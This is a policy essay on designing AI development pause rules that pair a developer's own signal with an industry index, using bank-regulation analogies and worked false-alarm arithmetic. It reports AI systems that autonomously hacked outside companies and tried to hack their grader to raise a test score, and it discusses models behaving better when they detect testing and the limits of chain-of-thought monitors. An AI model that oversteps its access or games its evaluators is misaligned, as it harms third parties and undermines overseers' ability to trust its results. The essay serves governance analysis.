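Karnofsky argues that a lone pause, besides being costly, might fail as a warning. There may be a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot persuade others that it is dangerous. A company that paused then might look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances but does not think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

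The grey zone is also a problem for a rule that takes effect only when the industry confirms a developer's alarm. If several companies use similar, inconclusive tests, they may all enter the grey zone together, but their combined results would not be much more convincing than one company's.

Karnofsky also predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Later events partly support this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training later that year, so companies do sometimes slow down alone. But no published threshold forced either decision, and the delays were far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might eventually require.

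### When one developer gets there first

Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model in January, its closest rivals are six months behind, and it needs four months to build adequate safeguards. If it pauses at once, it can release the model in May and still be two months ahead. Under a CoCo-style rule, the industry index does not cross its threshold until the rivals catch up in July. The developer may release the model in January, exposing the public to it for four months before the safeguards are ready. If the developer never builds them, the pause comes in July, when any delay does the most damage to its competitive position.

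A lone leader therefore loses less by pausing than anyone else would, yet the second condition blocks a pause in exactly this case. Anthropic's clause for a company in the lead handles this case much better. It also avoids the objection about useless pauses, since customers have no equally dangerous product to switch to.

A breach in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a danger is confined to one company. Axios reports that OpenAI's systems autonomously broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two companies that serve AI developers, to try to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. An index that counted only severe incidents would have recorded trouble at one developer, so OpenAI could have carried on if a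 pause had required trouble at several.

Amodei draws the opposite lesson and thinks every frontier developer should act as if this incident had happened to it. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The companies build similar systems in similar ways, so a failure at one is a warning about the rest. On this view, developers should act on that warning without waiting for others to have severe incidents of their own.

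An index could instead use the worst reading at any developer, so that one severe case would be enough to trigger it. But if the index includes the developer whose pause is in question, and the thresholds are the same, that developer's alarm meets both conditions and the rule has only one trigger in practice. If the index leaves that developer out, the lone leader again avoids a pause. Insurers face the same choice when they narrow an industry index to match their own business.

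How much this matters depends on how much harm one developer can do. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If that is even roughly right, a single frontier developer is more like Credit Suisse than a small bank, because its failure would endanger everyone before any industry average moved.

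### What could stand in for bankruptcy

McDonald could let a bank fail alone because bankruptcy would deal with it. In bankruptcy, the managers lose control, the owners usually lose their money, and creditors divide what remains. That prospect keeps managers careful. If the second condition of an AI rule spares a lone developer from a pause, some other process has to deal with that developer and give its managers a reason to be careful.

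A failing bank runs out of money, so its creditors eventually force it to act. Ordinary bankruptcy can't be relied on to stop a developer with a dangerously capable model. The developer may be richer than ever, because the abilities that make the model dangerous can also make it valuable.

A regulator could step in directly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block a model's release, and its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so weak. Giving governments this power would still be better than trusting companies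 to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Outside inspectors would be a poor substitute for a body with the power to stop a developer. Amodei has proposed giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to AI companies, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. Karpf is right that inspection alone would not discipline developers. Evaluators can make the developer signal more reliable by finding and reporting problems, but somebody else has to be able to stop the developer.

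Legal liability is closer to bankruptcy in its effect on incentives, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey AI regulations. But Amodei does not think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives do not align.

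A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Courts also act after the harm is done. When a bank fails, a court can usually divide the losses among people who knowingly took a financial risk, but it could not do the same for the victims of an engineered disease.

A restriction on the one developer would take effect sooner. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described how this could work in steps. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, executives could approve temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model for one subject. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If it could not keep the model secure, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training equally capable models until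 its security was good enough. Anthropic expected the harsher steps to be rare.

This is the closest equivalent to bankruptcy for a bank, because it applies only to the failing firm. Like a regulator's power to block one company's model, it is a trigger with a single signal. A pause rule with an industry condition therefore needs a backup rule without one, at least for dangers that a single developer could cause. The industry condition could still determine, for example, when to extend a restriction from one company's riskiest features to new model releases in general.

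### Pausing alone and pausing together

The argument about useless pauses depends on rivals not pausing. If one rule binds every frontier developer, rivals may pause too, which would considerably change the case for an industry condition.

If the developer whose dangerous requests moved to a careless rival adopts a CoCo-style rule by itself, it will pause at about the worst time, when the industry is full of strong, careless rivals, and successful misuse will rise from 1,000 requests to 1,600. If the rule covers the rivals too, they have to pause at the same time because their own signals are also above the threshold, so the requests can't move to a rival. The index then serves as a shared signal to pause. A CoCo-style rule is therefore a bad promise for one company to make but could be a reasonable one for a whole industry.

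*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, called for roughly this, although it did not propose a particular trigger. It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. According to the letter, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist. It called for an international effort to develop them. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government became involved.

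Amodei's first essay sets out three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately and unilaterally accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to the essay, a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial position and the United States keep its lead.

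Agreements among competitors raise legal problems, and Amodei says that some kinds would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse." Given that suspicion, a public body would be a safer owner of a joint trigger than the companies themselves. If the companies chose the index and its threshold, they would be deciding together when to hold back their products, which is the sort of agreement that antitrust law exists to prevent.

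Some people doubt that the companies want a joint slowdown. Axios described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed down but gains by racing whatever the others do. Karnofsky rejects that model for the conditions of early 2026. He argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If those companies also prefer racing to a joint slowdown, a promise to stop when they stop will achieve nothing, and stopping them would require an enforceable rule.

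*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes to influence other companies partly through legislation and partly by example. The essay still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though it says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei thinks a company can draw competitors toward better practices because job candidates who choose it for its safety record tell the competitors why, and the competitors then take an interest. The history of embedded evaluators gives this some support. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, and the White House later advocated similar steps across the industry. But giving evaluators access costs a company much less than withdrawing a product, so the example is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a pause.

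Lifland thinks the plan relies too heavily on slowing down within the United States. Getting the risk very low would probably take many years, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Development would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

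Lifland and Karnofsky disagree about what a pause by one side would communicate. Lifland expects it to make an offer of restraint more credible. Karnofsky thinks the party winning a race can most credibly offer a draw, and that stopping first could weaken its position. Lifland has the Chinese government in mind and Karnofsky mainly rival companies and US politicians, so both could be right. No frontier developer or government has tried a long pause of this kind, and the short ones of 2026 are poor evidence either way.

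One of Amodei's proposals avoids the question of who moves first. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models. Every company would face the same wait whatever its rivals were doing, so the rule would need no industry condition and could apply before the danger spread. Common limits on capability, such as the loss limits Pachocki proposed, would not need an industry condition either. The AI Futures Project estimates, with high uncertainty, that a 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is a modest gain.

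The dispute over China also affects the industry index. If the index covers only American developers, they may all pause while a Chinese company continues, and some of the dangerous requests can again go to that company. If it includes Chinese developers, someone has to measure models inside companies that may not admit foreign inspectors. Anthropic's second commitment has a similar weakness. It requires strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models are managing the risk, so one secretive company anywhere could keep it from applying.

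## Which measures could serve as the two signals

McDonald could build a trigger from share prices because exchanges publish them every trading day, anyone can check them, and no single bank dominates a broad index of financial firms. AI has no ready-made equivalent. Before a pause could depend on a measure, the measure would have to pass four tests:

1. It tracks the danger, so it changes when the danger does and not otherwise.
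2. It is available in time, which for a deployment pause usually means before the model reaches the public.
3. Outsiders can check it.
4. For the industry index only, one developer cannot move it much.

No existing measure passes all of them.

### Capability scores

The most obvious developer signal is a test of what a model can do, which a company can run before release. But Anthropic's biology tests showed that it is hard to infer a level of danger from a score. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) also quotes Pachocki as expecting models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it would with customers, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence of safety.

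Single benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) also wear out, because strong models eventually score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method familiar from exam design, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. Each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. In the usual form,

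expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, one that is a unit better 73%, and one that is two units better 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. A model does not have to take every test, so old and new models can share a scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

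Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Outsiders need Anthropic's data to recompute an AECI score, and they can normally recompute a public ECI score only after the model's release. But Epoch tested one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, before its release, so a public score could be available before release if the developer allowed it.

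### How much AI speeds up AI research

If the danger is automated research that nobody can control, a measure of how much AI research is automated would track that danger more closely than a general capability score. Anthropic's commitments to delay already rely partly on such a measure, and one of the thresholds is a doubling of the pace of progress.

The amount of code merged is easy to count but misleading. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Employee surveys are not much better. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers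 to such questions are hard to get.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied more on results. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

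This uncertainty is a serious problem for a threshold of 2, because the estimate of 1.9 falls just short and the data are too imprecise to distinguish it from 2.1. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. A version with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the data quite well.

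People also disagree about the cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) notes that the pace of progress at OpenAI doubled in a similar way in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic may have made the same one-off gain a year later, in which case its pace doubled without AI doing much of the research. A trigger would be far more usable if it depended only on the pace of progress, since fast progress leaves less time for safety work whatever the cause.

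One outside group, METR, has checked this measure, but other outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but everyone else has to trust its assessment.

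Even this limited check was useful. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but said it was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

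METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR did not publish this check until November 5, almost four months after July 15. Evaluators who worked inside the company all the time, as Amodei has proposed, could report much sooner.

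### Incidents and monitoring

An incident is in one way better evidence than a test score, because something has actually gone wrong, but that also means it comes late. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and seriously misbehave in one out of every 10,000, there will be 100 cases a month. The company will find about 20 of them if it reviews 20% of the tasks and about 80 if it reviews 80%. The count quadruples although the agents are no more dangerous, so a trigger based on it would penalize the company for reviewing more tasks.

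A rate avoids this problem, because 20 cases in 200,000 reviewed tasks is the same rate as 80 in 800,000. But outsiders would then have to verify how many tasks the company reviewed as well as how many incidents it found.

Another problem with an industry-wide count is that companies disclose different amounts. OpenAI publishes reports on misbehavior by its own models, and dprkay links to one about a breach of the company's research infrastructure on July 19. A developer that published no reports would add nothing to the count, so an industry that disclosed little would look safe. One developer that reported openly and had many agents could push the index over its threshold alone. The index would need common definitions and a legal duty to report before it could support a pause.

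The extent of monitoring is easier to quantify. A monitor is a program that watches what an AI agent does and flags suspicious behavior. If monitors cover 90% of a company's agent activity and catch 70% of the misbehavior that testers plant there, they would catch 63% overall. The company can produce this figure at any time, and outsiders can check it by planting misbehavior of their own.

A low figure matters only if the agents are capable of serious harm, so it would have to be paired with a measure of capability. The figure can also become outdated. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki expects today's main methods of auditing models to become less reliable. If the written reasoning stopped reflecting what a model was about to do, 90% coverage would mean much less than before. Testers would have to keep inventing new kinds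 of planted misbehavior, or the figure would stay high while the protection weakened.

### Why AI share prices give the wrong signal

The direct counterpart of McDonald's index would be an index of AI companies' share prices. It would be public and up to date but would fail the first test. In a banking crisis, the losses that make banks dangerous to everyone else also hurt their shareholders, so share prices fall as the danger grows. With AI, the abilities that create danger can also create profit, so share prices could rise as the danger grows.

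Suppose a new model adds 20% to a company's expected value but brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe the company out. The share price should rise by about 19%, since 1.2 × 0.99 is 1.188. If the catastrophe would do damage worth 100 times the company's value, the public's expected loss equals the company's entire value. The share price doesn't reflect this loss, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares.

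AI companies' revenue has risen along with capability. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. If share prices follow revenue, requiring a share index to fall before a pause can begin might block the pause during the most dangerous years.

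Reversing the condition, so that a rise in share prices permits a pause, would not help much. Share prices also rise when interest rates fall, and Alphabet's price reflects its advertising business as well as Google DeepMind's models. A large fall after an AI disaster would be a more meaningful signal, but it would come after the harm.

### Pretraining loss as a common limit

The most detailed recent debate about an industry-wide measure concerned pretraining loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 37% would have a loss of 1. Loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to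 the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on November 22, 2026, accepting that competitors would see the company's position more clearly. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

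The common limits that Pachocki proposed would begin with one tied to a stated milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought, and further limits would follow. They would restrict development, not deployment, but their form is close to a dual trigger because a developer would have to stop when its own model reaches the limit and the field still cannot monitor such models well enough.

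Pachocki's monitoring condition and the industry condition in a CoCo-style rule differ importantly in their defaults. Pachocki's condition holds until someone shows that the milestone has been met, so unclear evidence favors stopping, whereas the industry condition holds only once the index crosses its threshold, so unclear evidence favors continuing.

A company knows the loss early, during pretraining, which is the measure's great advantage. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. It may also give warning of a change of pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would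 take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index speeds up at the same point. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, for instance to reason before answering. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

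gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation for the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then it solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the long flat stretch before 2026. As Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss although they were nearly three years apart. If gw is right, much of the recent acceleration was catching up, and extending the line into 2027 would exaggerate what comes next.

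The flat stretch is also the best evidence against using loss alone. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside AECI scores for the same models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) makes the same objection. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses, but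 they scored 130, 133 and 140.

Epoch AI's public index gives very similar results to the AECI for OpenAI's models, with scores of 128 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5 and 147 for o3. This agreement helps address any suspicion that might arise because the AECI is a competitor's measure.

Pachocki had already named four difficulties: advances outside pretraining, comparing companies, connecting loss to tests that developers can act on, and not knowing how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules, even though companies might game it or shift their efforts to reinforcement learning. Their position seems right if other limits come soon, but a loss limit by itself could leave the fastest route to dangerous abilities unrestricted.

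### Comparing loss between companies

An industry index has to combine figures from several developers, but their published losses cannot be combined. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.65, so the second model wrongly appears far better. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any fixed limit.

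Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage would remove this difference. OpenAI employees responded to Davidmanheim's objection by saying that such adjustments are not hard. Changing the token system can also distort one company's record over time. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new token system the company introduced with GPT-4o.

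The other obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text. OpenAI uses a fixed set taken from its own codebase. Some text is much easier to predict, so a loss of 0.8 on one set may be a greater achievement than 0.7 on another. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Both curves seem to fall faster in 2026, though the change is less clear for Anthropic.

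Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text, which would make loss much easier for outsiders to check. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model that had trained on it would predict it unusually well. Loss on this text would not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so the industry would still need a capability index.

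### When the leading developer sets the index

The ECI is the strongest candidate for the industry index because it covers many developers, outsiders can check it, and it reflects gains from reinforcement learning. However, it measures ability rather than danger, so it doesn't account for safeguards. Whether a single developer can move the index depends on how it combines the scores.

At the end of 2025, the best scores in Epoch's public table were 154.0 for Google, 152.0 for OpenAI, 149.9 for Anthropic and 147.4 for xAI. Newer models have overtaken these, but the figures make a convenient example. Suppose Google then releases a model that scores 160 and nobody else changes:

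| How the index combines the scores | Before | After Google reaches 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of any developer | 154.0 | 160.0 |
| Average of the four | 150.8 | 152.3 |
| Median of the four | 151.0 | 151.0 |
| Best score of any developer except Google | 152.0 | 152.0 |

If the index is the best score of any developer, Google's score alone determines it. With a threshold of 153 for both signals, Google's score of 154.0 meets both conditions, so the second condition adds no further requirement.

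Leaving Google out of its own index restores the second condition. Google's index is then 152.0, so Google does not have to pause at 154.0 or even at 160, but only when another developer reaches 153. If OpenAI gets there first, both companies pause together, because each is above the threshold in the other's index. Google can no longer move its own index, but OpenAI controls when Google pauses. Using the median of the other developers would reduce any one rival's influence but delay the pause until more of them had reached 153.

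Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. When nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately, the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. An index based on the best model would have shown a change at one company as a change in the whole industry.

The scores are also too uncertain for a narrow threshold. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates ranged from 151.5 to 158.4 for Google's best model and from 149.0 to 157.0 for OpenAI's, so either model could have been above or below 153. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in the one built from coding tasks that give a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits.

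In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the developer and industry figures differed. Improvement in Anthropic's own models had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A rule that required both figures to exceed 1.5 would not have paused Anthropic. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. In that case, the industry figure would have prevented a false pause. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the industry figure might have blocked a pause because of how companies prepare for tests.

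Both figures come from overlapping benchmarks, so they are not independent evidence. If several developers' models had trained on leaked test questions, Anthropic's score and the industry's could rise together. It would be safer to base the developer signal on a measure from inside the company, such as how much planted misbehavior its monitors miss, and to use the other developers' median ECI score as the index. A leaked benchmark could then raise the index without changing the monitoring figure.

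## False, missed and late pauses

Suppose a regulator has a developer signal and an industry index, both imperfect. Requiring both to cross their thresholds before a pause will prevent some needless pauses and some necessary ones. A worked example can show how many of each it prevents and what those numbers depend on. The figures are illustrative because there are no measured error rates for AI pause triggers.

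### A thousand reviews

A regulator reviews 1,000 new models, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. Each signal crosses its threshold for 90% of the dangerous models (its detection rate) and 10% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate).

A rule based on the developer signal alone catches 18 of the 20 dangers, misses 2, and pauses 98 safe models. If the rule also requires a signal from the index, and the two signals err independently, it pauses 1% of the safe models (10% of 10%), or about 10. It catches 81% of the dangers (90% of 90%), so it misses 3.8 on average.

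The index has prevented 88.2 false pauses and caused 1.8 extra missed ones, a ratio of 49 to 1. The dual trigger is therefore better only if a missed pause does less harm than 49 false ones.

The dual trigger also makes each pause more credible. Only 18 of 116 pauses (16%) are justified with one signal, compared with about 16 of 26 (62%) with two. This is a strong argument for a second condition, because a regulator may soon lose its powers if five out of six of its pauses are needless.

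The break-even ratio has a general formula. If p is the share of reviews in which the model is dangerous, then

break-even ratio = (1 − p) / p × (fall in false-alarm rate) / (fall in detection rate)

In the example both rates fall by 9 percentage points, so the ratio equals the number of safe models divided by the number of dangerous ones, 980/20, or 49. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the ratio would be 9. The case for a second condition therefore weakens as dangerous models become more common.

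### When one fault moves both signals

Doctors face the same problem when they diagnose a disease only if two tests are both positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this the AND rule and stress that its accuracy depends on whether the tests tend to make the same mistakes. If f₁ and f₂ are the two false-alarm rates and d₁ and d₂ the two detection rates, then

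joint false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ + c₀

joint detection rate = d₁ × d₂ + c₁

The terms c₀ and c₁ are covariances. They are zero if the signals are independent, and positive if the signals tend to cross together among safe models (c₀) or dangerous ones (c₁).

A joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate rates. It also cannot fall below zero or below the sum of the two rates minus one, a bound that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives for detection. In the worked example, the joint detection rate must lie between 80% and 90%, which means 2 to 4 missed pauses. The joint false-alarm rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, which means 0 to 98 false pauses. If the signals always gave false alarms together, the second condition would prevent no false pauses.

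Suppose a common shock, such as a fault in a shared benchmark, trips both signals in 6% of safe reviews. If each signal's overall false-alarm rate is still 10%, each gives a false alarm in about 4.3% of the remaining safe reviews, independently of the other. The joint false-alarm rate is then about 6.2%, including the few cases where both signals give a false alarm by chance. That makes 60 false pauses instead of 10, and if detection stays at 81%, the break-even ratio drops from 49 to 21.

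METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has had a fault like this. The page estimates the length of tasks that each model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a human expert would need. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected these estimates. The page covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so a single mistake could distort both a developer's score and an industry average.

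Medical data show how much dependence between two signals can matter. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies of two ultrasound markers for Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper arm bone. The markers gave false alarms in 7.3% and 5.0% of unaffected pregnancies. If they had been independent, both would have given false alarms in about 0.4% of these pregnancies, but the estimate was 2.6%. Dependence also increased joint detection, as both markers flagged 28% of affected pregnancies, compared with the 12% expected under independence.

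Both markers measure the length of a limb bone, so their frequent agreement is unsurprising. Hudak and colleagues also studied two tests for strep throat, a clinical scoring rule and a rapid test for the bacteria. Their joint false-alarm rate was 2.4%, compared with the 1.7% expected if the tests were independent, and the data could not rule out independence. The same reasoning supports pairing two different kinds of signal, such as a monitoring measure and a capability index.

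The ultrasound figures also help test the worked example. Hudak and colleagues measure dependence with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that one marker is positive when the other is positive by the odds that it is positive when the other is negative. The ratio was 22 in unaffected pregnancies and 61 in affected ones. For two signals that each have a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, these ratios give a joint false-alarm rate of 5.4% and a joint detection rate of 87%. The 6% shock is therefore within the range seen in real tests.

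But the break-even ratio here is 72, higher than under independence. The dual trigger has 53 false pauses and 2.6 missed ones, so it prevents fewer false pauses but adds fewer missed ones. A common shock is most damaging when it affects only safe models, because it adds false pauses without helping to catch dangerous models.

### Dangers that leave the index quiet

The example has so far assumed that the index detects every kind of danger equally well. Suppose instead that 10 of the 20 dangers arise at one developer while the rest of the industry remains safe. For those 10, the index crosses its threshold only by chance, 10% of the time. The dual trigger still catches 81% of the other dangers but only 9% of the single-developer dangers (90% of 10%), so its overall detection rate is 45%.

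It now misses 11 of 20 dangers, compared with 2 for the developer signal alone. The break-even ratio falls to about 10, or to about 4 if the 6% common shock is also present.

| Rule and assumptions | False pauses | Missed pauses | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer signal only | 98 | 2 | – |
| Both signals, independent errors | 10 | 3.8 | 49 |
| Both, with a 6% common shock in safe reviews | 60 | 3.8 | 21 |
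| Both, with half the dangers at one developer | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Both, with the shock and the lone dangers | 60 | 11 | 4 |

Dangers confined to one company are a bigger problem for the dual trigger than the shock is. An index that draws on separate data could reduce the shock's effect, but a measure of other companies, however accurate, would not respond to a danger they do not share.

### A stricter threshold instead

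These comparisons overstate the benefit of the second signal, because a regulator can also reduce false pauses without an index by raising the threshold on the developer signal. A fair comparison is between a dual trigger and a single developer signal whose threshold is high enough to miss the same number of dangers.

Suppose the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for safe models and 2.56 for dangerous ones. A threshold of 1.28, halfway between, gives the original detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 1.69 lowers the detection rate to 81%, the same as the dual trigger's, and the false-alarm rate to 4.6%.

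The strict single signal therefore causes 45 false pauses, compared with 98 at the original threshold and 10 under the dual trigger. A stricter threshold would have prevented 53 of the 88 false pauses that the dual trigger prevents, without any index. Adding the second signal prevents the other 35 and cuts the false-alarm rate from 4.6% to 1%.

That is still a substantial gain, and the regulator could use it differently. If it lowered both thresholds to 0.93, the dual trigger would catch 90% of dangers, as many as the original single signal. Its false-alarm rate would be 3.1%, or 30 false pauses instead of 98. This version is better than the single signal however harmful a missed pause is, because it misses no more of them.

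The advantage depends on the premises, however. If the two bell curves are correlated strongly enough to give a joint false-alarm rate of 6.2%, the dual trigger catches 86% of dangers, but a single signal with the same detection rate has a false-alarm rate of only 7.0%. The index would then prevent about 8 false pauses in 980 safe reviews, which might not justify the trouble of building it. And if half the dangers arise at one developer, no pair of thresholds can match the single signal's 90% detection rate with fewer false pauses, because the regulator would have to set the index threshold so low that it was almost always met.

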